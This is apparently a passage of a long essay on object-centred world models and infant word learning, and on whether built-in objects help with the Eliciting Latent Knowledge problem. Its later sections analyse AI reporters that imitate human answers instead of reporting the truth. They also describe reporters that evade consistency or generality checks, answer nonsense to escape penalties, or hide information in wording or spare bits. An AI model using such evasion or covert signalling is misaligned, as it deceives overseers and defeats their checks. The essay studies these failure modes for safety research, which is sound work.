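In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton makes the general case against built-in structure. He argues that methods that improve with more computation eventually outperform other methods, and that developers should stop designing simple ways for machines to think about space or objects because "their complexity is endless". The results with larger language models fit his prediction about computation.

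In *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, by contrast, Luo, Li and Deng (2025) argue that language models have acquired complex abilities without the simple ones that children build on, such as an understanding that objects persist. This, they say, would explain why small changes to a task can make the models fail. They cite tests in which GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions but failed at working out how a scene looks from another position. Larger models were no better at the second task.

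Later progress counts against the broad form of this argument. General models have proved long-open mathematical conjectures, with computers checking the proofs step by step. If these models still lack core knowledge, this has not prevented them from reasoning reliably in mathematics. The argument holds up better for physical scenes, where Zhang and colleagues found errors in recent video generators. But these results may not apply to the strongest language models, and GPT-4o's failures are too old to show whether current models have the same weakness.

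Models also may not need slots to acquire core knowledge. Luo and colleagues see nothing in the architecture of current models that would prevent them from doing so, and they propose training on large amounts of synthetic data. Zhang and colleagues improved a video model this way. But such training might produce the right behaviour without variables that people can read, so the best reason to build in objects may be legibility rather than capability.

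### A slot that exists and a slot the model relies on

Slots make a world model legible only if they carry the information its predictions depend on. Brady and colleagues found signs of a mismatch in existing models. Each slot had more room than one object needed. The spare room held information about other objects, and the decoder apparently ignored this information. A probe trained on a ball's slot might therefore correctly report the position of a nearby block, even though changing the part of the slot it reads would not move the block in the output.

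The mismatch can also run the other way, when a part of the picture depends on several slots. Brady and colleagues measured this in their 2024 work by calculating how strongly each slot affects each pixel. One score records whether the slot with the strongest effect on a pixel matches the true object. Another reaches 100 only if no other slot affects the pixel at all. They compared several designs on scenes of simple solids that reflect one another:

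| Design | Strongest slot matches the object | Only one slot has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention, each slot decoded separately | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot attention, flexible decoder | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| General network, no added penalties | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| General network, penalties on interaction and capacity | 96.5 | 83.8 |

Slot attention with a flexible decoder gets an almost perfect first score, but the second score shows that other slots also have a considerable effect on the picture. Some of this effect is legitimate, because a reflection depends on two objects. The design that decodes each slot separately gets the best scores, but it can't reproduce the reflections. With the penalties, a general network achieved a division nearly as clean and could still draw them.

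These measurements concern small changes to slots in models that reconstruct a picture. A world model would have to pass the stricter test of control, in which replacing a slot's contents changes the predicted video to match. PLATO and AXIOM make this test easier to interpret because their predictions about objects must pass through the object variables. A network with both slots and dense features can predict from the dense features without using the slots, even if the slots divide the scene neatly.

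Dev and colleagues recommend that future systems keep the rich visual information and add mechanisms that select what belongs to each object. This could recover the lost capability, but it could also let the network bypass its slots. If developers want people to be able to trust the slots, they would have to either prevent this and lose some performance, or keep checking whether the network is doing it.

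## Whether a shared division into objects is enough for shared meaning

In Quine's example, a linguist hears a speaker say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. Pointing can't settle whether the word refers to rabbits, to their undetached parts or to stages of their lives. The linguist might point at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A "yes" would favour the whole rabbit only if the linguist has translated "same" correctly. The speaker's word might instead mean "part of the same animal as", in which case "gavagai" could still refer to rabbit parts.

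According to Williams's *Gavagai again* (2008), Quine claimed that the choice among these readings generally has little effect on which sentences count as true. Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what words refer to. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates this argument from a second one about translating whole sentences. The argument about reference is the one that matters for world models, because even if a network keeps each object in its own slot, people still have to work out which words go with which slots.

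Quine also had a view about how children come to refer to objects, which Carey (1994) sets out and disputes in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?* On this view, a toddler learns "Mama", "red" and "water" in the same way, by learning how much of what goes on around them counts as each. A child who says "bottle" may be responding to "bottlehood", as adults respond to rice, which they can want more of without counting the grains. Recognising bottles by shape would not show that the child thinks of them as individual objects, because adults tell spaghetti from macaroni by shape without counting the pieces. Quine held that the child gets the idea of one bottle, or the same bottle as yesterday, only by learning words such as "a", "another" and "same" and adjusting their meanings to one another.

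Carey defends the opposite view, that children already have concepts that specify what to count and use them to learn these words.

### Blickets and stads

*Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991) divides Quine's view into two claims. The first is that before children learn the grammar of counting, the difference between objects and substances plays no part in their thinking. The second is that even if children notice the difference, they do not yet think of objects as individuals.

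They tested children of about two, most of whom had little command of this grammar. A child might see a T-shaped metal plumbing fitting and hear "This is my blicket." The experimenter then showed the child a plastic fitting of the same shape and three pieces of the metal, and asked which was the blicket. In other trials the child saw a cream or gel in a distinctive arrangement and heard "This is my stad." The child then chose between a different substance in the same arrangement and the original substance in a different number of piles.

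In their first experiment, the objects had more striking shapes than the piles, so children might have chosen whatever matched the most noticeable property. The second experiment reversed this, with plain objects such as wax kidneys and with substances in elaborate shapes. These are the percentages of choices that matched the original in shape and number:

| Age | Word for a solid object | Word for a substance |
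|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 89 | 32 |
| 2½ years | 91 | 16 |

The pattern was nearly the same as in the first experiment. Hearing the more informative "a blicket" instead of "my blicket" made no reliable difference, and two-year-olds who used the grammar better in their own speech did not choose differently. A general preference for whole objects doesn't explain the result. When the experimenters just asked children which item they wanted to play with, the children picked the whole object 65% of the time.

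This is strong evidence against the first claim, but Carey concedes that it does not rule out the second. Solid things keep their shape when moved and creams don't, so a child might recognise "blicketness" by shape and "stadness" by texture without thinking of either as something to count.

Carey answers that number affected the children's choices. Three pieces of metal can't be a blicket if a blicket is a single object, whatever kind of object it is. In an earlier experiment by Soja, the alternative was one whole object of the same material but a different shape. Children of two and a half chose the matching shape 73% of the time, compared with 93% in a similar group whose alternative was three pieces. If the children had relied only on shape, the two groups should have done equally well.

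Treating the number of pieces as just another visible similarity, as a follower of Quine could, doesn't explain why the same children gave number so little weight when the word was for a cream. Carey also cites the infants who inferred two cylinders when nothing crossed the gap between two screens. These infants treated bodies as separate individuals long before they could have learned the word "another".

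The drop to 73% also shows that dividing the world into bodies does little to determine what a word means. Soja and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds take "blicket" to refer to whole objects of the same kind as the first one, but aren't yet good at telling which properties make two objects the same kind.

### What differs between languages

English grammar treats "cup" and "sand" differently, since one can say "three cups" but not "three sands". Japanese grammar has no such systematic distinction, so if Quine were right, Japanese children should have trouble distinguishing objects from substances. *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology* (Imai and Mazuka, 2007) describes an earlier study in which Imai and Gentner taught new words to speakers of both languages. From the age of two, both groups extended words for complex objects differently from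 words for substances. The groups differed on simple solids such as the wax kidney. English speakers extended its name to things of the same shape, Japanese adults mostly to things of the same material, and Japanese children to each about equally often.

Imai and Mazuka repeated the test without a new word, asking only which item was "the same". They also tested English speakers with a new word in a grammatical form suited to an object or to a substance. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched in shape:

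| Participants | Complex objects | Simple objects | Substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 4 years, no word | 63 | 30 | 9 |
| English, 4 years, no word | 57 | 45 | 32 |
| Japanese adults, no word | 80 | 27 | 17 |
| English adults, no word | 95 | 73 | 50 |
| English adults, object grammar | 93 | 79 | 50 |
| English adults, substance grammar | 48 | 15 | 13 |

Every group matched by shape most often for complex objects and least often for substances, but language affected where each group drew the line between objects and substances. For English-speaking adults, a change of grammar was enough to make them treat the kidney-shaped piece of wax as a material rather than as an object with a shape.

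The difference between languages need not reflect different ontologies. Barner, Li and Snedeker (2010) suggest that English speakers assume an unfamiliar noun names countable things because most English nouns do. This explains the results of experiments that used new words better than the results of those that did not. However, *Shared Principles of Individuation Underpin Object–Event Correspondences Cross‐Linguistically* (Lee and Papafragou, 2026) cites work by Li, Dunham and Carey in which the differences disappeared when people had no access to labels. Participants in the experiments without new words may have silently named what they saw.

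Lee and Papafragou's own experiments compared adult speakers of English and Mandarin, which also lacks this grammatical distinction. One tested whether people notice rearranged parts more readily in an object, such as a vase, than in a substance, such as clay. Speakers of both languages followed the same principles in these experiments. The Mandarin speakers also knew some English, but their proficiency in it did not affect the results.

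People therefore seem to share the division into objects and substances, with a flexible boundary between the two. A question about a lump of wax could be about the lump or the wax, and a world model that represents the lump perfectly would not show which one the speaker means.

### From one cow to the next

A toddler hears an adult call an animal a cow, then points at a different cow and says "cow". *Do constraints on word meanings reflect* (1997) describes the puzzle: each use of a new word fits a vast number of hypotheses, yet children usually find the adult meaning after one or a few encounters. Psychologists call this fast mapping. Wentworth and Lorell's inference from it, that most of the work of picking out referents happens before the child hears the word, has roughly these steps:

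1. Children often apply a word correctly to a new case after one or a few examples.
2. So few examples can pick out a meaning only if few meanings were in play.
3. The word did not supply this short list, so the child had it already.
4. Adults and children understand each other, so their lists must largely match.

To illustrate the second step, suppose a child receives a million bits of visual information at a time, and any way of sorting these inputs into "cow" and "not cow" is a possible meaning. There are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A child who thought all sortings equally likely would need a separate answer for each input.

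The second step, as stated, is too strong. A child can learn a word with an enormous number of possible meanings if most of them are very improbable. Establishing a meaning with prior probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits of evidence, so if the child gives "cow" a prior probability of one in eight, three bits are enough. Similarly, two people from the same small town can arrange to meet "at the station", although the world has thousands of stations. The argument therefore shows that adults and children favour similar meanings, but not that only a few meanings are possible.

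The third step leaves open where the list came from. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that children learn most of it before they hear the word, by finding structure in what they see, but some of it could be innate.

The division into bodies can narrow the possible meanings of a new word by making "cow's leg" and "cow together with the fence" unlikely. But it leaves "cow", "animal", "brown thing" and the name of that particular cow, and the toddler has to choose among these to apply the word correctly to the second cow. In *Possible names*, Bloom describes a constraint that helps. Children asked to sort things may put a dog with a bone, but when they work out what a new word means, they look for things of the same kind as the thing it first named.

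Children also need a way to recognise a kind. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) cites experiments by Landau, Jones and Smith as showing that by age three, children extend a noun for an object to things of the same shape. But shape is only a rough guide. In a study by Frank Keil, ten-year-olds were certain that an antelope would not become a giraffe if a surgeon gave it a long neck.

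### Does the world supply the candidates?

One explanation of why adults and children favour similar meanings is that the world makes some ways of summarising it much more useful than others. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth proposed, is that many different kinds of mind will converge on the same summaries for this reason. Wentworth and Lorell have tried to make part of it precise with the idea of a natural latent. Suppose that someone's observations come in parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A hidden variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

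- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, the parts give no further information about one another: P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to determine Λ.

These conditions explain the result about Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions with different variables. Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, so she can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Bob's variable satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. The quantities Alice computes from X₁ and from X₂ are then independent but always equal, which is possible only if neither varies. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's. If Bob's also satisfies redundancy and Alice's also satisfies mediation, the same reasoning works in the other direction, and the two variables carry the same information.

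A rigid object comes close to meeting these conditions in two ways. If we treat a teacup as a cloud of particles moving through a room, we can work out its shape from the particles' positions at any one moment, because the shape stays the same. Given the shape, we can work out its path from any one particle, because the particles move together. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that nouns for such objects refer to clusters of similar shapes and verbs to clusters of similar paths.

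This gives a reason to expect a predictive model to find bodies but not puddles, since observing one drop from a puddle does little to help predict where the other drops will go. But Wentworth and Lorell present the account as a sketch with large gaps. One unanswered question is which features determine whether two shapes belong to the same cluster, which is again the question of what makes two things the same kind.

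The other explanation is that people have similar priors. They have similar brains and bodies, and they grow up having to make themselves understood. The need to be understood may matter a lot. People sitting around a table see it from different angles, so to talk about it they need descriptions that do not depend on where anyone sits. A network trained to predict the picture from one camera could represent everything relative to that camera and still predict well.

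The explanations have different implications for an AI that has different priors but learns from the same world. If candidate meanings come from the world, a capable enough AI should arrive at much the same ones as humans, and its priors should mainly affect how quickly it gets there. If they come from shared priors, the AI might watch cows for years without ever giving "cow" a high probability as the meaning of a word.

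The mathematics of natural latents does not show which of these explanations is right, because it assumes that Alice and Bob already divide their observations into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that different agents agree about which things are near each other in space and time. This is a modest assumption, but it requires a shared prior or earlier learning by both agents.

Some evidence from trained networks favours priors, since V-JEPA 2 did not match ZWM after training on the same children's videos. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that V-JEPA 2 would catch up with more data.

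### Observers with different senses and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems form the same abstractions, it is mainly because they are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue, even if it explores the same world as one with a colour camera.

To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. Players move a cursor and can change the colour of the square under it. One player earns points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. The other earns points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first player's program will probably refer to "top half" and "bottom half", and the second's to "rim" and "middle". The players see the same grid and have the same abilities, but divide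 it differently.

A defender of the hypothesis replies to the essay that goals and constraints may differ as long as they require fairly general capabilities. In the defender's view, each environment has a separate, countable set of natural abstractions. A weak or narrow system may use only some of them, depending on its senses and goals, but a general and capable system will need almost all of them. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. The defender accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

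The reply makes the hypothesis clearer but harder to test, because a defender can attribute any current disagreement to one system being too narrow. The objection is also weaker for bodies than for other concepts. Nothing in the grid moves as a unit, so only the scoring gives a player a reason to group squares. A teacup's parts move together whether someone wants to drink from it, sell it or avoid breaking it. Kinds depend more on goals. A gardener's division of plants into flowers and weeds would be no use to a botanist, although both see the same individual plants.

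### Teaching words to a network that starts with objects

If a division into objects helps people learn words, it might also help a network. In 2024, Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn without one. Their system, CVCL, learned from video recorded by a camera on one child's head, together with what adults were saying. It turned video frames and utterances into lists of numbers and learned to make the lists similar when a frame and an utterance occurred together. Learning from such data is difficult partly because adults often mention things that are small, partly hidden or not yet in view.

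Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, added objects to this system. Their version, BabyMind, uses a ready-made segmentation model to outline the things in several frames around each utterance. It links outlines that look alike into short records, which the researchers call object files, and learns to match the utterance to at least one of them. In the test, the system got a word and four pictures and had to choose the right picture, so guessing would give 25%. Over 15 categories with 100 trials each, the results were:

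| System | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| CVCL, retrained by Silva and colleagues | 70.2 |
| BabyMind | 72.8 |
| BabyMind without matching words to objects | 70.3 |
| BabyMind without linking objects across frames | 72.1 |

The gain is small, and part of it could be chance, because the figures come from a single training run of each version. Accuracy rose where one would expect, from 29% to 42% for baskets and from 26% to 39% for feet, which are often small or in cluttered scenes, but it fell from 86% to 75% for balls. Dividing the picture into objects seems to have mattered more than following them through time, since removing the links between frames lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

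CVCL had already learned most of these words without explicit objects. But the test only requires matching a word to a picture, and a system that responded to "ballness" in Quine's sense would do as well as one for which "ball" meant an individual ball. A test like Soja and colleagues' would be more informative, such as a choice between one ball and several pieces of a ball. BabyMind also does not show that the division into objects can be learned from the child's video, because its outlines come from a model trained on other data.

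### Matching concepts without labels

People and networks might be able to match their concepts without words. Wentworth and Lorell tried a simple case with a well-known set of measurements of about 150 iris flowers. They ran the same clustering method twice from different starting points and compared the clusters. Each run's cluster labels contained about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing a flower's label in one run left only about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other, so the two runs found nearly the same groups. But this was an easy test, because both runs used the same method and the same four measurements of each flower.

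Matching is also possible in principle without shared examples, if the concepts have similar relations to one another in both systems. Suppose a person rates how alike three things are, and a network has three unlabelled clusters:

| Person's concepts | Similarity | Network's clusters | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and bottle | 0.8 | A and C | 0.7 |
| Bottle and dog | 0.2 | A and B | 0.2 |
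| Cup and dog | 0.1 | B and C | 0.1 |

The only matching that puts the similarities in the same order makes A the bottle, B the dog and C the cup. More concepts provide more evidence, but also more matchings to search. Fifteen concepts have 105 pairwise similarities and about 1.3 trillion possible matchings.

The method fails if two concepts have the same relations to everything else. If the cup and the bottle were equally unlike the dog, the table would not show which was which. The method also assumes that the two systems have the same concepts, so a person could be misled if the network had a cluster for "things on tables" and none for cups.

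### Scrambled interpretations

Quine used a more general version of this problem to argue that reference is indeterminate. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument. A proxy function π assigns to each object a different object to stand in for it. In the simplest case, π shuffles the objects, so that no two have the same stand-in. Now reinterpret the language in two steps:

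1. A name that referred to the object a now refers to π(a).
2. A predicate that was true of an object x is now true of π(x) instead.

Every sentence keeps its truth value. Suppose a diamond is on a pedestal and a vase is on the floor, and let π swap the two. "The diamond" now refers to the vase. "Is on the pedestal" is now true of an object if the object π swaps it with is on the pedestal, so it is true of the vase. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is still true, even though the name and the predicate have both changed meaning.

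This scrambling does no harm to someone who only wants correct answers. If the two changes cancel out in every possible scene, the scrambled interpretation gives the same answers as the intended one, even in scenes that people can't check. This is also true of "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part", as long as one reinterprets "same" to match.

Training on human answers rewards any interpretation of the network's variables that makes those answers true, and there is little logical reason to expect only one such interpretation. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has an interpretation on which they are all true, and a large network has many variables from which to build one. The harmful interpretations agree with the intended one in the scenes people have labelled but disagree with it elsewhere. A reporter could therefore read out the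 network's variables faithfully and still attach the wrong words to them. This problem is separate from that of the human simulator, which bypasses the network's variables.

A shared division into bodies can greatly reduce the number of possible interpretations. Suppose a network describes a scene with 60 yes-or-no variables, and we want to know which patterns of values mean "the diamond is on the pedestal". If any patterns could, we would need to be told whether the sentence is true in each of the 2⁶⁰ possible scenes, or about a billion billion. Now suppose we know that the variables describe six bodies with ten properties each, and that the sentence is about one property of one body. The sentence must then match one of the 60 variables, and be true either when that variable is on or when it is off. That leaves 120 interpretations, which seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions could in principle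 narrow down to one, since 2⁷ is 128.

Much of this reduction comes from assuming that the sentence is about a single property. The division into bodies makes that assumption reasonable, because a network without that division might spread the diamond's position over all 60 variables. But the assumption would exclude questions about how many diamonds there are. The calculation also assumes that the network has a variable for the property. If the network tracks the stone but does not distinguish diamond from glass, none of the 120 options would let people determine whether the stone is real.

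The calculation also depends on having the right seven scenes. Suppose a lamp in the vault comes on automatically whenever the diamond is on the pedestal. "The lamp is lit" is also a property of one body, and it fits every answer people give while the lamp works. A thousand more scenes with a working lamp would not rule it out. People would need a scene in which the lamp is broken and they know where the diamond is.

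## What object structure would change in eliciting latent knowledge

The fourth premise is that if a world model divides the world into bodies as people do, people can map their questions onto its variables and distinguish that mapping from an imitation of human answers. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator is the mapping and the human simulator is the imitation. Both give correct answers in every scene that people can label, so selecting between them requires something other than the labels. Program length might work, because training can favour shorter programs and a predictor that tracks bodies may need only a short direct translator.

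### When translation is shorter than imitation

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising the reporter for complexity. The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for interpreting a video, while the direct translator only has to specify how the predictor represents the concepts people ask about. If the predictor's variables are close to those concepts, the translator should be simpler and the penalty should favour it.

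However, the simulator's length depends only on the person it imitates, while the translator's length can grow with the predictor. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents rigid bodies, the translation is fairly short. If it represents molecules, the translation needs another step, and atoms and fields would each add more. At some point, the translator becomes longer than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues admit that nobody could add such layers forever, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't remove this worry. It shows when one agent's variable is a function of another's, but that function could be extremely long.

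Christiano and colleagues work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor represents every cell. People see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one made of five cells that moves diagonally. The translator needs the exact pattern of cells for each object, but the simulator only needs to know how people expect the object to behave. As objects get larger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells and the descriptions of behaviour grow more slowly, so beyond some size the simulator may be simpler. The translator would not need these patterns if the predictor tracked the objects themselves.

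We can make a similar comparison for the vault with invented numbers. One predictor divides the room into 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 positions and stores some physical measurements for each. Another keeps a list of 50 bodies, each with a location, a shape and a motion. Suppose that:

- The human simulator takes 1,000,000 bits to specify.
- Any direct translator needs 1,000 bits of general rules, such as what it means for one thing to be on another.
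- For the predictor with positions, the translator also needs a pattern for each object. If each object fits into a cube of 30 × 30 × 30 positions, with one bit per position, the pattern takes 27,000 bits.
- For the predictor with bodies, the translator only has to say which entry on the list is the object. Six bits are enough, since 2⁶ is 64.

The total lengths, in bits, are then as follows. All of them are illustrative:

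| Reporter | Questions about one object | Questions about 40 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, predictor with positions | 28,000 | 1,081,000 |
| Direct translator, predictor with bodies | 1,006 | 1,240 |
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

For questions about one object, the direct translator is much shorter than the simulator, whether or not the predictor has bodies. This is why Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for each narrow type of question. For questions about 40 objects, the penalty favours the direct translator only if the predictor has bodies.

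The example probably exaggerates the advantage. A translator for the predictor with positions could use cohesion instead of the patterns, grouping positions whose contents move together. That rule is short, and it would give the translator its own list of bodies, so the reporter would have one of the infant principles even though the predictor did not. Having a million positions on a regular grid would therefore mainly make the translator slower rather than longer. The predictor with bodies may also need a longer translator than the table suggests. If the diamond can occupy a different entry in each scene, the translator has to recognise it by its properties, which takes more than six bits.

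### Penalties on time, late results and inconsistency

If object structure mainly saves time, penalizing computation may be a better way to use that structure. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer how a person would interpret the whole video, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred. Christiano and colleagues object that the training scenes may be easy for a person to interpret. The simulator would then need only a modest, fixed amount of computation, whereas a translator that had to consult much of a predictor with ten trillion variables would be slow. They find this counterexample less discouraging than the earlier ones, since people might find training scenes that are hard for a simulator. If the predictor represented the scene as a list of bodies, the counterexample would be weaker still, because the translator could ignore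 most of the predictor.

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, but the direct translator can read the diamond's location earlier. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late results. However, Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then steals it only if nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not it is. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict their belief will finish before the direct translator does. Tracking the diamond doesn't help, because any theft would come after the camera is rigged.

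Developers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. The direct translator is specific to one predictor, whereas the simulator works with any predictor that produces a video. But a simulator could escape the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and answering nonsense if they didn't match. This check requires little extra code if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor that applied the same few principles to every object might be fairly simple, so object structure could even weaken this penalty.

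People could also compare the reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose the predictor has learned that a harmless-looking action helps to corrupt the camera. After this action, it gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond will look safe about half of the time. People don't understand the action and would give each possibility a 1% chance, so whenever the diamond looks safe, the simulator gives the two explanations equal probability. Overall, it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance of a successful defence, but only a 0.5% chance of both. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. Such patterns could be signs of a simulator, but a reporter might learn which patterns people look for and avoid them.

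A continuity check would catch a reporter that says the diamond is on the pedestal and a moment later that it is in another building, but it wouldn't catch a simulator of people, which will give continuous answers because people expect them. The simulator's answers are consistent because it looks for a story that fits the video, whereas the direct translator's are consistent because it reports connections already in the predictor. In a simple example from Christiano and colleagues, one neuron represents "the diamond is in the room" at ten minutes, another represents it at 11 minutes, and a strong connection links them. They were probably most excited about judging reporters by the reasons for their consistency, although they could not say exactly what a reason is. If the predictor kept a lasting record of each body, people would at least know where to look for such a connection, which may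 be a bigger advantage than a shorter translator.

### A theft, a replica and a false signal

How much object structure helps depends on what happens in the vault. Suppose the predictor keeps a record of each body and uses these records to make its predictions.

In a hidden theft, a shutter closes in front of the pedestal. A hatch opens under the diamond, which falls into a tunnel, and a thief takes it away. The camera shows only the shutter. A person watching would assume the diamond was still behind it, so the human simulator reports that it is on the pedestal. The predictor also has the sequence of actions, including the command that opened the hatch. Because objects move along continuous paths, the diamond must be somewhere on a path from the pedestal through the hatch, and the predictor's record of the diamond gives its location. The direct translator reads this record as it would in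 an ordinary scene and reports that the diamond is gone.

People could also test the record without knowing the truth about the hidden scene. They could change the diamond's recorded location back to the pedestal, have the predictor continue with the shutter open, and see whether the diamond appears in the predicted video. If it doesn't, the predictor isn't using the record. But a predictor may lose track of a hidden object, as V-JEPA 2's usually did, leaving people no accurate record to test.

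In the second case, the thief also sends a glass replica up through the hatch before the shutter opens. The predictor now has records of two stones with different histories, but the records don't determine which one is "the diamond". If the owner means the stone that was there this morning, its history is enough to show that it is no longer on the pedestal. If the owner wants to know whether the stone on the pedestal is a diamond, the translator needs a variable for its material, which the infant principles don't provide. The distinction matters if the owner unknowingly bought a glass stone, because there would be no diamond on the pedestal even if the stone had never moved.

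Tracking can also miss a gradual swap. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone replacing a chair one tiny piece at a time within a minute. By the infant principles, a single connected body stays in place throughout. It is debatable whether it is still the same chair, but they would reject the answer that nothing has happened to it. They care more about why the chair looks the same than whether it is the same. To explain why, the predictor would need to record the parts as well as the whole.

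In the third case, an attacker feeds an old recording into the line from the camera and then steals the diamond. The decisive fact is now the source of the signal. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that the vault's predictor has to model the camera as well as the world. The infant principles apply to bodies in front of the camera, but an attacker can copy, delay or replace the camera's signal without moving any of them. Christiano and colleagues list several ways a video can mislead. Tracking bodies might help if someone put a moving picture in front of the lens, since the picture is itself a body, but it would not reveal that the data had stopped coming from the camera.

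If the recording never stops, the real diamond's location no longer affects the video. Tracking it then does little to improve the predictor's accuracy, so the direct translator may have nothing to read. Object structure could make this worse, because the recording shows a cohesive, continuous diamond, and a network that forms slots by reconstructing images will have a slot for that diamond. A reporter that reads this slot will answer that the diamond is there, just as the human simulator does. To avoid this, the predictor would need separate variables for what is in the room and what the video shows, and another for whether the two are still connected.

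### Mistaken labels, borrowed concepts and messy ontologies

Systematic mistakes in the labels still favour the human simulator, however short the direct translator is. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that shared variables don't prevent this. Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. People could penalise only answers they are confident are wrong, have another AI point out how they might be mistaken, or recheck the examples that most influence the reporter.

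Object structure could help indirectly by reducing the number of labels the reporter needs. Labeling a billion examples without a mistake requires an error rate of around one in a billion. For 10,000 examples, a rate well below one in 10,000 would be enough. A reporter that only had to pick entries from a list might need a few dozen examples, which people could check very carefully.

However, a predictor with humanlike concepts might also make people simpler to simulate. To predict a video with people in it, the predictor needs some model of how they think, which the reporter could reuse. If the predictor also represents objects as people do, a simulator could reuse those object concepts too, applying them only to what the camera shows. In the illustrative example, this might shrink the simulator from a million bits to a few thousand, not much more than the translator's 1,240. Christiano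 and colleagues doubt that sharing parts with the predictor makes the problem easier, but they still focus on reporters that simulate people without such help, since these can arise whether or not the predictor models people. A better reply is that even with reused concepts, the simulator has to interpret the scene again from the video alone, whereas the translator uses the predictor's existing interpretation. A penalty on computation time could therefore still favour the translator.

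It is also unclear whether objects are where the main difficulty lies. Christiano and colleagues describe three types of mismatch between an AI's ontology and a person's:

- **Lower-level.** The AI represents atoms where people think of solid bodies.
- **Higher-level.** The AI might predict society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing any individual's beliefs.
- **Messy.** The AI's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level versions of human ones. For instance, rules about how to think might be mixed up with beliefs about the world, or the AI might reason directly from a tangle of correlations.

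*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that a clean physical mismatch is unlikely, and that the right translation would probably be relatively easy to pick out if one did occur. It describes messy mismatches as by far the biggest worry. The infant proposal therefore deals best with clean physical mismatches, the type the report presents as least worrying.

A supporter of the proposal could reply that built-in object structure might prevent some of the messy representations, because a network that has to describe a scene as a list of bodies can't describe it as a set of tangled correlations. But this applies only to scenes made up of solid bodies, and only if the network has no other way to represent them. Otherwise, it could keep a tidy set of object slots and do its reasoning elsewhere.

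### Making the predictor work through human concepts

One remedy is to make the predictor use human concepts to reach its predictions. Some of the entries proposed this when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new approaches to ELK after publishing its report. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

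In one approach, the predictor stops partway through its computation and translates its state into human concepts. A second AI reasons with those concepts and returns the result, which the predictor uses to finish its prediction. A direct translation might save the predictor some work, but a human simulator would not, because it would already have done the reasoning itself. However, the predictor could also benefit from a description that has almost nothing to do with the vault. It could describe an imaginary scene in which a computer runs a calculation the predictor needs. If the computer's output affected what happened next in the scene, the second AI would carry out the calculation.

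A related approach rewards the reporter when its answers help another AI with a task such as predicting the video. The reporter could then hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check. The Alignment Research Center's example of such a question is what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

Requiring predictions to pass through a list of bodies would remove any choice of wording, but the list could still carry hidden information. Suppose, for illustration, that a room is ten metres long. A location along one wall can be given to the nearest millimetre in 14 bits. If the network stores this in a 32-bit number, 18 bits are left over. Fifty bodies with three coordinates each would have 2,700 spare bits between them. Developers could remove the spare bits by rounding, but the predictor might then lose useful details. A strict list would also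 leave out whatever isn't a property of a body, such as whether the camera's signal is genuine, unless the developers added a variable for it.

Object structure bears on several other prize-winning approaches:

| Approach | ARC's counterexample | What records of bodies would change |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reporter read only a small, fixed part of the predictor | The fact may have no fixed place | The diamond's location has a fixed place if its record does |
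| Require answers to change smoothly when the predictor's state does | The predictor may store sentences, in which adding "not" changes everything | Recorded locations change smoothly, but answers such as "on the pedestal" can still change suddenly |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, then see whether its other answers still make sense | The reporter may treat the change as a coded instruction and make up suitable answers | People can change the record themselves and look at the predicted video |
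| Train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors | A predictor may start to use a completely different way of predicting | Every predictor in the series would have to use bodies |

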